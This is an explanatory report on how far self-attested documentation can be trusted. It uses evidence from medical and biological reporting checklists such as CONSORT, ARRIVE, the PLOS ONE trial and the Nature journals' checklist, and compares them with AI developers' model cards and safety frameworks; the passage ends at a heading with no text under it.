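# Can self-attested safety documentation be trusted? Evidence from reporting checklists in medicine and biology

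## What self-attested documentation is and what makes it informative

A self-attestation is a statement that a party makes about its own work or product, with no outside check. Examples include a tax return before any audit and a manufacturer's declaration that a toaster meets the electrical standard. Researchers in medicine and biology self-attest when they submit a paper to a journal with a form certifying that the paper contains the required information. Companies that develop AI models self-attest when they publish documents on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Most readers cannot inspect the trial or the model themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust the statement. Researchers have studied the journals' forms for decades. AI developers' documents are much newer, and the journals' experience is the closest thing to a long-term test of self-attestation.

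### Checklists in medical and biological journals

Medicine has reporting guidelines because readers often could not judge a trial from its published report. A randomised trial assigns participants to treatments by chance, and its result deserves trust only if the researchers did this properly, hid the assignments from anyone who might be influenced by them, and accounted for everyone who dropped out. Many reports omitted these details. "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done," the statistician Douglas Altman wrote in 1996. That year a group of researchers and editors published CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out the current version, which has 30 items, ranging from the trial's registration number to its limitations, and a diagram showing how many participants entered, left and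 reached the analysis. They settled the list through a three-round survey that began with 317 participants, followed by a meeting of 30 experts.

CONSORT is one of many reporting guidelines. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* defines these as checklists, flow diagrams or structured texts that guide authors in reporting one type of research and are developed using an explicit method. The network, an international initiative to improve health research reporting, listed 606 of them by January 2024, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024). One is ARRIVE, for animal research, which the journal PLOS ONE made compulsory for some authors as an experiment.

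A reporting checklist turns a guideline into a form with a row for each item, where the author enters the page or section of the manuscript that covers it. Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed form with every trial report, and authors following BMJ's *Reporting guidelines* upload it as a separate file titled "Research Checklist". Wang and colleagues read the author instructions of 559 biomedical journals and found that not all of them endorsed the guidelines and that authors had no uniform way to show they had followed one. Many journals endorse a guideline, which can take just a line in the instructions, but do little to ensure that authors comply. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (Blanco, Altman and colleagues, 2019) calls the steps a journal takes to ensure compliance "implementation" and distinguishes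 them from endorsement.

The form measures completeness of reporting, which is the share of required items that a document contains. It does not measure how well the work was done. For example, an author who writes that nobody in the trial was blind to the treatments has fully satisfied the item on blinding. For this reason, Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality.

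### Documents from AI developers

A model card is a short document that a developer voluntarily publishes with an AI model, covering its uses, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists the usual contents as intended uses, foreseeable misuses, performance figures for different groups and settings, a description of the training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats. Several of the cards that NTIA compared cited the same paper by Mitchell and colleagues but differed widely in what they disclosed.

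System cards originally described how several models work together in one product. Developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) now use the name for a long report that accompanies a new release and covers the safety tests, their results and the safeguards the developer added. Some call this report a model card or model report. The developer usually runs most of the tests and always decides which ones to describe.

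A frontier safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, are early examples. Much of a framework consists of promises, which are hard to verify because there is no conduct to compare them with when the framework is published, and by the time there is, the developer may have revised the text.

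### Three questions, and the word "blinded"

Whether people can trust such documents depends on three questions: whether attesting improves the document, whether the attestation matches the document, and whether the document matches the facts. Each question needs different evidence. To learn whether attesting improves papers, researchers compare papers whose authors had to complete a checklist with papers whose authors did not, ideally after assigning the requirement at random. To learn whether the attestation matches the paper, someone has to read the paper against its checklist and count false ticks, which are answers that claim an item is present when it is not. Checking the paper against the facts requires a source outside it, such as the trial's protocol, its raw data or the people who ran it.

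A claim about blinding can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Blinding a trial means keeping people in it from knowing who received which treatment. Under CONSORT, authors state who was blinded (item 20a) and how (item 20b). Suppose an author enters "page 6" for item 20a, and page 6 says only that the trial was "double-blind". A hurried checker would accept the entry, but a strict one would mark it as a false tick because the phrase doesn't identify who was blinded. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) cites a review of 83 trials reported as double-blind, in which 41 reports did not name any blinded group. Readers can't work out who was blinded from the term alone, either. In another study the paper describes, 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of people they thought the term covered.

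Suppose that page 6 names the groups: participants, doctors and the people who collected the data. The attestation then matches the document, but the statement on page 6 may still be wrong. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the companion article on the guideline's reasoning, reports a survey of authors from 200 trials reported as double-blind. Respondents described 18 different combinations of blinded groups, and about one trial in five had not blinded participants, healthcare providers or data collectors.

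Public records offer another check, though a rough one. *Discordant Information on Blinding in Trial Registries and Published Research* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the papers from 1,340 trials with the trials' entries in public registries, where researchers are supposed to describe a trial before it starts. The paper and registry entry were inconsistent about who was blinded in 1,080 trials (80.6%). This figure is better read as a measure of how seldom an outsider can confirm the claim from the registry alone than as a rate of false statements, because the study counted missing information in either record as an inconsistency, and researchers sometimes change a plan for good reasons.

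Even an accurate account of a procedure may mislead a reader. *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot'alora G. and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the drug MDMA as double-blind, and the assessors who scored the symptoms did not know who had taken what. But at the end, 49 of the 52 participants who answered in the MDMA group were certain or thought that they had received the drug, and 33 of 44 in the placebo group also guessed correctly. The paper reports these numbers, but a reader who saw only a tick beside "blinding" would assume that participants were blinded far more effectively than they were. Such guesses are hard to interpret, as Hopewell and colleagues point out, since patients who feel better may infer that they had the real treatment. Most readers have no such evidence to interpret, because only 8% of a sample of 300 reports of blinded trials contained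 anything about the risk of unblinding.

Researchers also sometimes do work that they don't report. Hopewell and colleagues note trials whose reports left out how the researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments, although the protocols showed that they had concealed them properly. A missing item in self-attested documentation is therefore weak evidence that the work wasn't done.

### How much a tick is worth

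The likelihood ratio measures how informative a claim is. It is how often people make the claim when it is true, divided by how often they make it when it is false. At a ratio of 1, the claim is worthless as evidence because people make it equally often either way. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before seeing the attestation by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 papers actually report a certain item, so the probability that any one paper does is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Authors tick the box for 95% of those 200 papers, which makes 190 true ticks. How informative a tick is then depends on how often authors also tick the box for the other 800 papers.

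| Share of the other authors who tick anyway | Likelihood ratio | True ticks | False ticks | Probability that a ticked item is in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 190 | 160 | 54% |
| 5% | 19 | 190 | 40 | 83% |

Authors who reported the item tick its box at the same rate in all three rows. The probability that a ticked item was actually reported ranges from 23% to 83% because authors who did not report it tick the box at different rates. In the top row, a tick raises the probability by only about three points. An empty box there is more informative, lowering the probability from 20% to about 6%, because few authors who reported the item leave its box empty.

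The share of ticks that turn out correct is a poor measure of a checklist because it can be high even when the ticks add little information. If 900 of the 1,000 papers contained the item and authors behaved as in the top row, about 91% of ticks would be correct, little more than one point above the 90% a reader could have assumed without the form. The ratio also depends on the claim the tick is meant to support. A tick might be good evidence that the word "blinded" appears on page 6 but almost no evidence that the participants were blind.

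### The case for attestation and the case against

Supporters of compulsory checklists point out that authors forget things. Blanco and colleagues argue that authors may pay little attention to an editorial or a recommendation in the instructions, but that a form requiring a page number for every item may push them to comply. An author who finds no page to cite can still add the missing sentence. There is some evidence in favour. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which 25 of 27 CONSORT items were more completely reported in journals that endorsed the guideline. They add that this cannot prove causation. For example, careful authors may prefer such journals.

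A form also records who made each statement, so false ones can be attributed. An omission from a paper is easy to excuse as an oversight or a matter of space, but an author who writes "page 6" on the form has made a claim that anyone with the paper can check. How much this deters false answers depends on whether anyone checks and on what happens when they find one.

The argument against trusting self-attested documentation is that ticking a box takes almost no effort. Authors want their papers accepted, and if no one checks the form against the manuscript, a false tick helps them as much as a true one. Even honest authors can push the likelihood ratio towards 1 by filling in the form hastily or reading an item generously. Blanco and colleagues also found this concern in the literature: requiring a checklist does not guarantee adherence, so editors and reviewers have to check, and the average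 clinical reviewer is very unlikely to have the methodological expertise to do so. A completed form may even do harm, because an editor who sees it may reasonably conclude that somebody has dealt with the reporting, and skip a check that a blank form would have prompted.

These arguments are largely compatible. A checklist can remind authors to improve a paper even when their ticks are unreliable, but the completed form is then nearly worthless as evidence. Problems arise when an institution introduces a checklist as a reminder and later treats the completed forms as proof.

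### Where the comparison with AI developers may fail

The obvious difference is that AI developers have more at stake commercially, though the difference is one of degree. Industry funded 1,135 of the 1,340 trials that Zhang and colleagues examined, so medical reporting involves commercial interests too. But an academic author risks a rejected paper, while an AI developer is describing its main product, often in the week it goes on sale and with competitors reading.

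AI development is more secretive than clinical research. A trial usually leaves a protocol, a registry entry and patient records, which an investigator may be able to obtain. NTIA recounts that OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training or how the dataset was built. Developers have some good reasons for withholding such details, including security, but whatever the reason, withholding them makes it harder for a reader to check the document against the facts.

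AI developers also publish their own documents, so no editor can refuse publication until a missing item is added. Many journals barely use that power, and Wang and colleagues describe two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which reminding peer reviewers of specific items did not improve reporting. But journals at least work from a list that others drew up. Developers largely choose their own headings, and NTIA found that the resulting differences make it hard to tell obfuscation from things the developer does not know. With no list to complete, a developer can also omit information without falsely ticking a box.

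The last difference is that there are far fewer system cards than journal papers. Researchers can sample hundreds of papers by different authors and estimate how often a ticked checklist item is false. Only a handful of companies write system cards for frontier models, a few each per year, so any percentage would mostly reflect the habits of one or two firms. The small number does let outsiders read every document closely, and a company that will soon publish again may have more reputation to protect than the author of a single trial. The reasons an unchecked statement loses its value should carry over from journals to AI developers, but the error rates should not, so a false-tick rate from animal research shouldn't be used as an estimate for system cards.

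## The PLOS ONE trial of a compulsory checklist for animal research

Kilkenny, Browne and colleagues (2010) introduced ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research, in *Improving Bioscience Research Reporting*. The name is short for Animal Research Reporting of In Vivo Experiments. They had reviewed 271 articles on animal experiments and found that 4% did not give the number of animals in the methods or results. Their guideline, modelled on CONSORT, lists 20 items that every paper on live animals should cover, including the animals' species, sex and housing, and the statistical methods. More than a thousand journals later endorsed it. But Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues (2020), who revised the guideline, conceded in *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* that reporting had not improved as expected.

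The IICARus trial, led from the University of Edinburgh, tested a stronger measure than endorsement by requiring authors to fill in a form at PLOS ONE, which was publishing about 5,000 papers a year on live animals. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. The trial directly tested whether attesting improves a document when nobody checks the attestation.

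### How the trial worked

Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to two groups. PLOS ONE handled 844 as usual, encouraging authors to follow ARRIVE without asking for a checklist. For the other 845, the journal emailed authors to say that their manuscript could not go forward until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist that gave the page where the manuscript addressed each item. If no checklist arrived, staff asked once more and, if there was still none, let the manuscript proceed. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

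Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. If they had known that someone would later grade the papers, they might have taken more care in both arms. Staff were to tell any author who asked about the extra request that some members of the editorial team pursued improvements more intensively than others, but no author asked.

The researchers scored the 672 manuscripts that the journal accepted, 340 from the ordinary arm and 332 from the checklist arm. Staff first removed the checklists from the files so that the assessors could not tell which arm a paper came from. The 42 assessors included volunteers recruited through social media, who had to pass a test on practice manuscripts first. Two people independently scored each paper against 108 questions, and a third settled their disagreements. Before finding out which papers belonged to which arm, the researchers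 dropped six questions that ARRIVE did not strictly require. They then grouped the answers into 38 subitems.

Some subitems matter much more than others for judging whether a result is biased. The Landis four, named after the first author of a 2012 article in *Nature*, are randomisation, blinding, sample-size calculation (how the researchers chose the number of animals) and excluded animals (those they left out of the analysis). Hair and colleagues cite evidence that papers omitting such information tend to overestimate the effects of treatments.

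### What the checklist changed

The trial's main outcome was the share of papers that met all the subitems, which was zero in both arms. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems under ordinary handling and 39.5% in the checklist arm, a gain of about one subitem in 38. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only subitem with a statistically significant improvement was husbandry, the conditions in which the animals lived.

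| Share of accepted papers reporting | Ordinary handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 subitems | 0% | 0% |
| Husbandry | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| All of the Landis four | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Randomisation | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Blinded outcome assessment | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Sample-size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Excluded animals | 12.6% | 14.5% |

The percentages for all of the Landis four represent five and three papers. The last four rows come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in the protocol and did not test for statistical significance.

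The checklist also delayed publication slightly. Manuscripts spent a median of 9 days in the editorial office instead of 6, though part of that was time the authors took to return the form.

The trial gives only indirect evidence on whether the forms matched the papers. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist arm, 301 came with a completed form, and none of those 301 papers reported everything that ARRIVE asks for. Any author who entered a page number for every item therefore made at least one false entry. But some authors may have honestly left rows blank and submitted the manuscript unchanged. The researchers did not analyse how authors filled in the forms, so the trial does not show how common false entries were.

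### Why husbandry may have improved when blinding did not

Researchers know their laboratory's light cycle, room temperature and feed, which are often the same from one experiment to the next, so an author who forgot to report them can easily add them at submission. But if the person measuring the outcome knew which animals had received the drug, it is too late to blind the experiment. The author can either not mention blinding or admit that it wasn't done, and admitting it gives reviewers something to criticise.

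Hair and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for all of their results. Authors could just as easily have added their funding sources and the funders' role, but the share of papers reporting these was almost the same in the ordinary arm (51.5%) and the checklist arm (52.7%). Only one of the 672 papers adequately described the animals' characteristics and health before the experiment, although many laboratories must have had this information. A late reminder probably helps only with items that are easy to fix, and evidently not with all of those.

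Randomisation looks like a counterexample, because it is a precaution and its reporting rose by 12 points. The checklist presumably reminded some authors to mention randomisation they had done. Others may have stated that they did not randomise, which the assessors also counted as reporting. The checklist may also have prompted some authors to use the word loosely. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors*, a review of 297 papers, found that 195 mentioned randomisation but only 11 fully described how the researchers had done it. The PLOS ONE assessors read only the papers, so they could not tell whether a newly reported precaution had been taken.

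If authors can't fix the most important omissions at submission, a checklist would do more good earlier. Percie du Sert and colleagues suggest that funders and ethics committees ask for a description of the study design in line with ARRIVE, when researchers can still add blinding to the experiment.

### How far to trust the null result

The main outcome, whether a paper met 100% of the subitems, was a poor test of the checklist. The median paper met fewer than 40% of them, so the checklist could have improved reporting a great deal without bringing any paper to 100%. The results for individual subitems are better evidence, but the trial has weaknesses that could hide a real effect on them.

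In the checklist arm, 31 of the 332 papers had no completed form. When Hair and colleagues excluded these papers, the results barely changed, with husbandry at 74.7% instead of 74.1%.

Disagreement between assessors could matter more, because scoring errors that affect both arms equally tend to shrink a real difference between them. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It ranged from 0.90, for whether the title named the species, to −0.03, for whether the paper specified the unit of analysis (for example, a single animal or a whole cage). A null result on the unit of analysis is therefore very weak evidence that the checklist had no effect on that item. The assessors agreed more on precautions against bias. *Impact of an Intervention to Improve Compliance With the ARRIVE Guidelines*, Sena's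 early conference abstract on the trial, reports agreement of 73% to 91% on six such questions, so scoring errors are a weak explanation for the null result on blinding.

The trial was also too small to detect modest improvements. The researchers planned for 200 papers per arm, to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in one subitem, with a strict threshold because they were testing 38 subitems. They ended up with more than 330 papers per arm, enough by a rough calculation to detect a rise of about 15 percentage points. The share of papers reporting a sample-size calculation doubled, but the increase was well short of statistical significance. Hair and colleagues reply that only a much larger effect would justify the extra work for authors. That is a reasonable judgement about whether the policy is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the checklist had no effect.

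The original ARRIVE guideline put randomisation and blinding into a single subitem, so the planned analysis could not detect a change in randomisation alone. Compliance with that subitem rose only from 8.3% to 10.5%. Counted separately, reporting of randomisation seems to have improved by somewhere between 5 and 20 percentage points. That would be a worthwhile improvement if real, but the researchers separated the two only in the exploratory analysis, and one striking result among several unplanned comparisons may be due to chance.

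The checklist arm scored higher on 29 of the 38 subitems, lower on six and the same on three. Most of the differences were a few points, and the subitems are not independent, so the count is only suggestive. Still, it fits a weak general improvement better than no effect. The checklist probably made papers slightly more complete, but nearly all of them still lacked the information a reader needs to judge bias.

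### Journals that endorse ARRIVE

Studies of ARRIVE endorsement, like those of CONSORT endorsement, are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) compared 236 papers on anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare from five journals that supported ARRIVE and two that did not. In the supporting journals, the average share of fully reported items rose from 55.3% in 2009, the year before the guideline appeared, to 60.5% in 2015. In the other two, it rose from 51.8% to 60.2%. The comparison group had only two journals, and authors everywhere may have become more aware of reporting standards, but there is no sign that endorsement helped. Similarly, *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* found no significant change in the reporting of most items between papers from 2008–2009 and those from 2014–2016.

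*Reporting quality of animal research in journals that published the ARRIVE 1.0* reports a more favourable result, based on 943 papers from journals that had published a version of the guideline. Reviewers rated a paper "poor" if it earned less than half the available points. The share of poor papers fell from 46% in the five years before ARRIVE to 26% in 2014–2019 and 10% in 2021. Much of the second drop could come from a change of journals, since 347 of the 398 papers from 2021 appeared in journals not sampled earlier. Poor papers were also less common in journals whose instructions made ARRIVE mandatory (7%, against 20% in the rest), but there were only three such journals, and they may differ from the others in many ways.

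In the same data, 38% of the papers that were not poor mentioned ARRIVE, compared with 3% of the poor ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 12, so a mention looks like good evidence that a paper covers at least half of what it should. Some of this association must reflect differences between journals. A mention is no evidence of full compliance, which none of the 943 papers achieved.

Authors do sometimes claim full compliance. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a Danish survey, examined 250 studies from 2018. In 18 of them, the authors stated that they had complied with ARRIVE, but none came close to doing so. Three of the papers included a checklist, and the reviewers found inconsistencies between the checklists and the published text. For example, authors had marked important welfare information as "not relevant". Three checklists are too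 few to give an error rate, but researchers have made larger comparisons with CONSORT forms, which provide a better estimate.

### ARRIVE 2.0 and the Essential 10

Percie du Sert and colleagues cite the PLOS ONE trial as evidence that the guideline fails when journals do not enforce it. They also accept that few journals have the staff to check a paper against the whole list. Their 2020 revision therefore splits ARRIVE into an "Essential 10", which they regard as the minimum, and a "Recommended Set" of 11 further items. Experts from 19 countries helped rank the items by their importance for judging whether findings are reliable. The Essential 10 includes all the Landis four, and randomisation and blinding now have an item each. Husbandry, the one subitem that clearly improved at PLOS ONE, is in the Recommended Set.

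The new wording also makes it harder for authors to omit details. They have to state whether they randomised, who knew the group allocation at each stage of the experiment, and whether they excluded any animals, even if they excluded none.

Reporting has remained patchy since then. In the 943-paper study, the papers from 2021 came from journals that had published ARRIVE 2.0 only the year before, yet 78% did not explain how the researchers chose the sample size and 89% gave no criteria for including or excluding animals. Reporting also varies considerably by field. *Still to ARRIVE at adequate reporting of orthodontic studies involving animal models* found no sample-size calculation in 32% of 384 studies published from 2018 to 2023. In the review of pancreatic cancer papers, none of the 297 fully reported its inclusion and exclusion criteria. These surveys show how well papers meet the shorter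 list, but not whether making authors complete it would help, which would take another trial like the one at PLOS ONE.

The NC3Rs, the British centre for reducing and refining animal experiments that coordinated ARRIVE, now warns in *Journals* that a checklist is insufficient unless staff verify it. It points to better results where editors followed up, as at the Nature journals. Its *ARRIVE Implementation Action Plan* sets out three levels for journals. At the lowest, they endorse and publicise the guideline. At the next, they require an Essential 10 checklist and have staff or editors assess every animal paper, ideally after peer review. They publish the paper only if its authors supply whatever is missing. The top level extends this to all 21 items. PLOS ONE's policy, which the NC3Rs quotes as an example, still only encourages authors to comply.

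The journals of the American Association for Laboratory Animal Science chose a different approach, announced in *The ARRIVE 2.0 Guidelines* (2024). Since January 2025 they have required manuscripts on hypothesis-driven studies to follow a template with separate sections for randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions. Previously, authors had to address randomisation or blinding only if a reviewer asked. If authors don't report blinding, the template now leaves an empty section, which a reviewer can spot without comparing a form with the paper.

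## The Nature journals' checklist for life-science papers

In May 2013, two years before the PLOS ONE trial, *Nature* and its sister journals introduced a compulsory checklist, and their editors followed up on the answers. Reporting of the Landis four in animal studies then improved far more than it did at PLOS ONE. Much of the improvement came from authors stating that they had not taken a precaution.

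### What the policy asked of authors and editors

In an April 2013 editorial announcing the checklist, Nature conceded that journals add to the problem of unreliable research when they don't scrutinise results or publish enough detail for others to assess them. The checklist focused on a few experimental details that readers need to interpret a study but that authors often report incompletely. The journals also removed length limits on methods sections and promised to consult statisticians on some papers.

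Nature's instructions for authors, *Reporting Life Sciences Research* (2013), required a statement about randomisation and blinding for every animal experiment, "even if simply to state that blinding was not possible". Authors also had to report whether they had used statistical methods to choose the number of animals. The rule was looser for in vitro experiments, such as those on cells in a dish, where readers were to assume there had been no blinding if authors did not mention it.

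Authors generally completed the form during revision, though the timing varied. Nature Methods' *Reporting standards to enhance article reproducibility* says the journal would ask for it when a manuscript went back to reviewers, whereas Nature Neuroscience asked for it before the first round of review.

The April editorial promised that editors would "more systematically ensure" that papers contained the key details, but did not say how. *Promoting Transparent Research Methods, Protocols and Data to Reduce Irreproducibility* (Hufton, 2015), a talk by one of the publisher's managing editors, describes the process. By then, authors filled in the form before review and updated it with each resubmission, and referees could see it. The journals did not publish the form, but before formally accepting a paper, editors made sure that the relevant information was in the manuscript, a check that nobody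 made at PLOS ONE.

### The before-and-after study

The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019), in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?*, compared papers submitted to the Nature journals in the 18 months after the change with earlier papers from the same journals. To see whether reporting was improving everywhere, the group also matched each paper with one on a similar topic that appeared around the same time in another publisher's journal. The sample included 443 papers from the Nature journals and 436 from elsewhere. A researcher removed names and dates so that the assessors would not know which papers came after the change. Two people scored each paper, and a third settled disagreements.

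Before the policy, none of 203 animal studies in the Nature journals reported every Landis four item that applied to it. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. In the other journals, one of 164 studies did before the policy and one of 189 did after.

The group originally planned to call the policy a success if 80% of papers complied, but only 16.4% did. Before looking at any data, it switched to testing whether the share of papers that complied had changed at all, and it acknowledges the switch as a limitation. The 80% target was very demanding. If the four items were independent, about 94% of papers would have to report each one for 80% to report all four. In an earlier survey of 1,073 papers from leading British institutions, only one reported all four.

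### Doing and disclosing

A paper passed an item if it stated whether the researchers had taken the precaution. The study counted the "yes" and "no" answers separately, and most of the gain was in papers stating that the researchers had not taken it.

| Animal studies in the Nature journals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Report that they used blinding | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Of the rest, make some statement about blinding | 1.6% | 55.3% |
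| Report a sample-size calculation | 2.0% | 14.8% |
| Of the rest, make some statement about sample-size calculation | 1.6% | 58.4% |
| Describe the method of randomisation | 1.8% | 11.2% |
| Of the rest, make some statement about randomisation | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Report excluded animals | 13.9% | 30.7% |

After the change, 42 papers reported blinding and another 73 discussed it without reporting that they had done it. For sample-size calculations, the numbers were 27 and 90. A journal could therefore truthfully advertise that 63% of its papers now address blinding, but a reader would be badly wrong to conclude that most of the experiments were blinded.

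It is unclear how much of the rise from 4.0% to 22.8% reflects more blinding, because the assessors could not tell new precautions from existing ones that authors had begun to report. As at PLOS ONE, most authors probably saw the form too late to change their experiments, though some may have blinded extra experiments that referees requested.

The publisher's own survey suggests that some habits changed. According to the National Academies' workshop report *Checklists and Guidelines* (2020), 78% of responding authors said they used the checklist to some extent in their work, whether or not they planned to submit to a journal. Like the checklist itself, this figure relies on self-attestation, and it is easy for authors to claim some use.

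### Why an admitted "no" is useful

An author who blinded an experiment has no reason to deny it, so the statement "we did not blind" is strong evidence that the experiment was not blinded. Failure to mention blinding is much weaker evidence. When a paper includes the statement, readers know to allow for the possibility that the researchers' expectations influenced the measurements.

Admissions also make the positive answers more credible. Suppose the 73 papers that discussed blinding without reporting it were all honest admissions. Then even if all 42 claims of blinding were false, 42 of the 115 authors who had not blinded, or 37%, would have made a false claim. Without the admissions, the data would set no upper limit on this share. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017) make a similar argument in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*,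 a separate study of the same policy. Among the *Nature* papers that addressed each item, 47% reported that the researchers had not randomised, 55% that they had not blinded and 40% that they had not estimated a sample size. Han and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial truthful reporting. These figures show that many authors were willing to give unflattering answers, but they can't confirm that the positive answers were true.

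A form should therefore make it easy to answer "no". If it has space only for a page number, an author who skipped the precaution must leave a conspicuous gap or cite a page that doesn't support the entry. Nature's instructions gave such authors an acceptable sentence to write, and the April editorial accepted that exploratory studies cannot be as statistically rigorous as tests of a hypothesis. If journals began rejecting papers because of an honest "no", authors would soon learn to answer "yes".

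Treating silence as a "no", as the journals did for in vitro work, is less effective than requiring an explicit answer. After the change, only 23% of in vitro studies mentioned blinding, compared with 63% of animal studies. The rule may not explain the whole gap, since blinding may seem less relevant to experiments on cells. But under that rule, readers can't tell whether an author who doesn't mention blinding forgot to report it or didn't do it.

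### How much of the change the checklist caused

The study was not randomised, and the journals introduced the checklist alongside other changes. Longer methods sections gave authors room for details they might previously have cut, and editors and referees probably paid more attention to reporting. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the checklist and these other changes.

Biologists' growing concern about irreproducible research at the time can't explain much of the result. If it did, the matched papers should have improved too, and only 5% of them addressed blinding after May 2013. The matching is weak, however, because the comparison papers came from 198 journals, few of which resembled *Nature* in prestige or in how closely editors work on papers. PLOS ONE supplied the most. The NPQIP group warns that its results do not show an improvement relative to similar journals.

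Han and colleagues help fill this gap by comparing *Nature* with *Cell*, an equally prominent journal that recommended reporting the same details but had no form. They examined 20 animal studies from each journal in early 2013 and another 20 from each in early 2015.

| Share of papers that address the item | *Nature* 2013 | *Nature* 2015 | *Cell* 2013 | *Cell* 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 15% | 85% | 5% | 0% |
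| Blinding | 35% | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| Sample-size estimation | 5% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

With 20 papers in each group, one paper moves a percentage by five points, so the exact figures mean little. They are also higher than the NPQIP group's, perhaps partly because Han and colleagues gave each paper credit for information in an earlier article it cited. But differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and *Cell* is a much better comparison than a mixture of 198 journals.

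An automated analysis of methods sections supports the same conclusion. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric for Assessing Biological and Medical Science Methods* (2020) reports that *Nature*'s average score for rigour and transparency rose by nearly two points within a few years of the 2013 push, mainly because more authors addressed blinding, randomisation and the animals' sex. The journal *PNAS* published several reports calling for more rigour, but its score rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

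Agreement between assessors in the NPQIP study ranged from 98% on whether a paper named the species to 50%, no better than chance, on whether the compared groups had similar variance. The result for the Landis four is more reliable than that range suggests, because assessors had to match the reference answers on those items perfectly for three papers in a row before they could start. Random scoring errors would also be unlikely to produce a large rise in one set of journals and none in the other.

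A more serious gap is that the researchers never saw the checklists that authors had completed. Over a third of the later animal studies still did not mention blinding, although the journals required a statement about it. Either authors left the item blank and editors let it pass, or both thought the paper covered it and the assessors disagreed. Stricter enforcement would address the first problem, and clearer wording would address the second. The study provides good evidence that the policy improved papers, but without the completed checklists it cannot show how often authors ticked items falsely.

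### Why the Nature journals did better than PLOS ONE

Requesting a checklist at PLOS ONE raised the reporting of blinding by less than half a percentage point, while reporting of blinding in the Nature journals rose from about 6% to 63%. The Nature journals started lower, so they had more room to improve, but they also finished far above both arms of the PLOS ONE trial.

Timing may explain part of the difference. PLOS ONE asked for its form before review, when authors did not know whether the journal wanted the paper. *Nature* required the form before review and an updated one with every revision, according to Han and colleagues, who checked the procedure with the editors. Authors revising a paper for *Nature* have a realistic hope of acceptance and are rewriting the text anyway. If Han and colleagues are right about the procedure, a journal can ask for the form early and still see a large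 improvement, provided that it asks again later.

The length of the form may also matter. The Nature checklist had ten items and displayed the Landis four prominently, while the ARRIVE form covered everything from the title to the funding. Shai Silberberg of the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke argued at the workshop that authors overlook crucial items in a long list. He noted that even in journals endorsing CONSORT, only 45% of trials adequately reported how researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments. His argument is plausible, but neither study varied the number of items. A short list is also easier for an editor to check, so its benefits are hard to separate from those of enforcement.

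*Nature* has more bargaining power with authors than almost any other journal, but it was just as powerful before 2013. *Two Years Later* (Baker, Lidster and colleagues, 2014) examined papers from before and after all the Nature and PLOS journals endorsed ARRIVE, and says in its subtitle that journals were not yet enforcing it. *Cell* had similar power but only recommended that authors report the details, with little effect. Prestige is evidently not enough by itself, and it may not be necessary either. The NPQIP group notes that *Stroke*, a specialist medical journal that began requiring such details after 2009, achieved similar levels of reporting.

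That leaves enforcement as the best-supported explanation. In Science Editor's *Three Approaches to Support Reproducible Research*, three of the publisher's editors attribute the checklist's success to making it mandatory and monitoring compliance. They have an interest in saying so, and they don't report how many papers editors sent back, but their account fits the pattern across journals. Reporting improved substantially where editors insisted on the details, and little or not at all where journals recommended them or collected a form without reading it. The evidence is indirect, because no trial has used the same form for all papers and randomly assigned which forms were checked.

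The three editors call enforcement resource-intensive and sometimes frustrating. When 13 journals later tested a shared checklist of 42 items, editors spent an average of 24 minutes on each manuscript, according to the National Academies. That is short compared with the time it takes to review a paper, but it adds up for a journal that publishes thousands of papers a year. In the same test, two assessors agreed on some items little more than chance would predict.

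### Public reporting summaries

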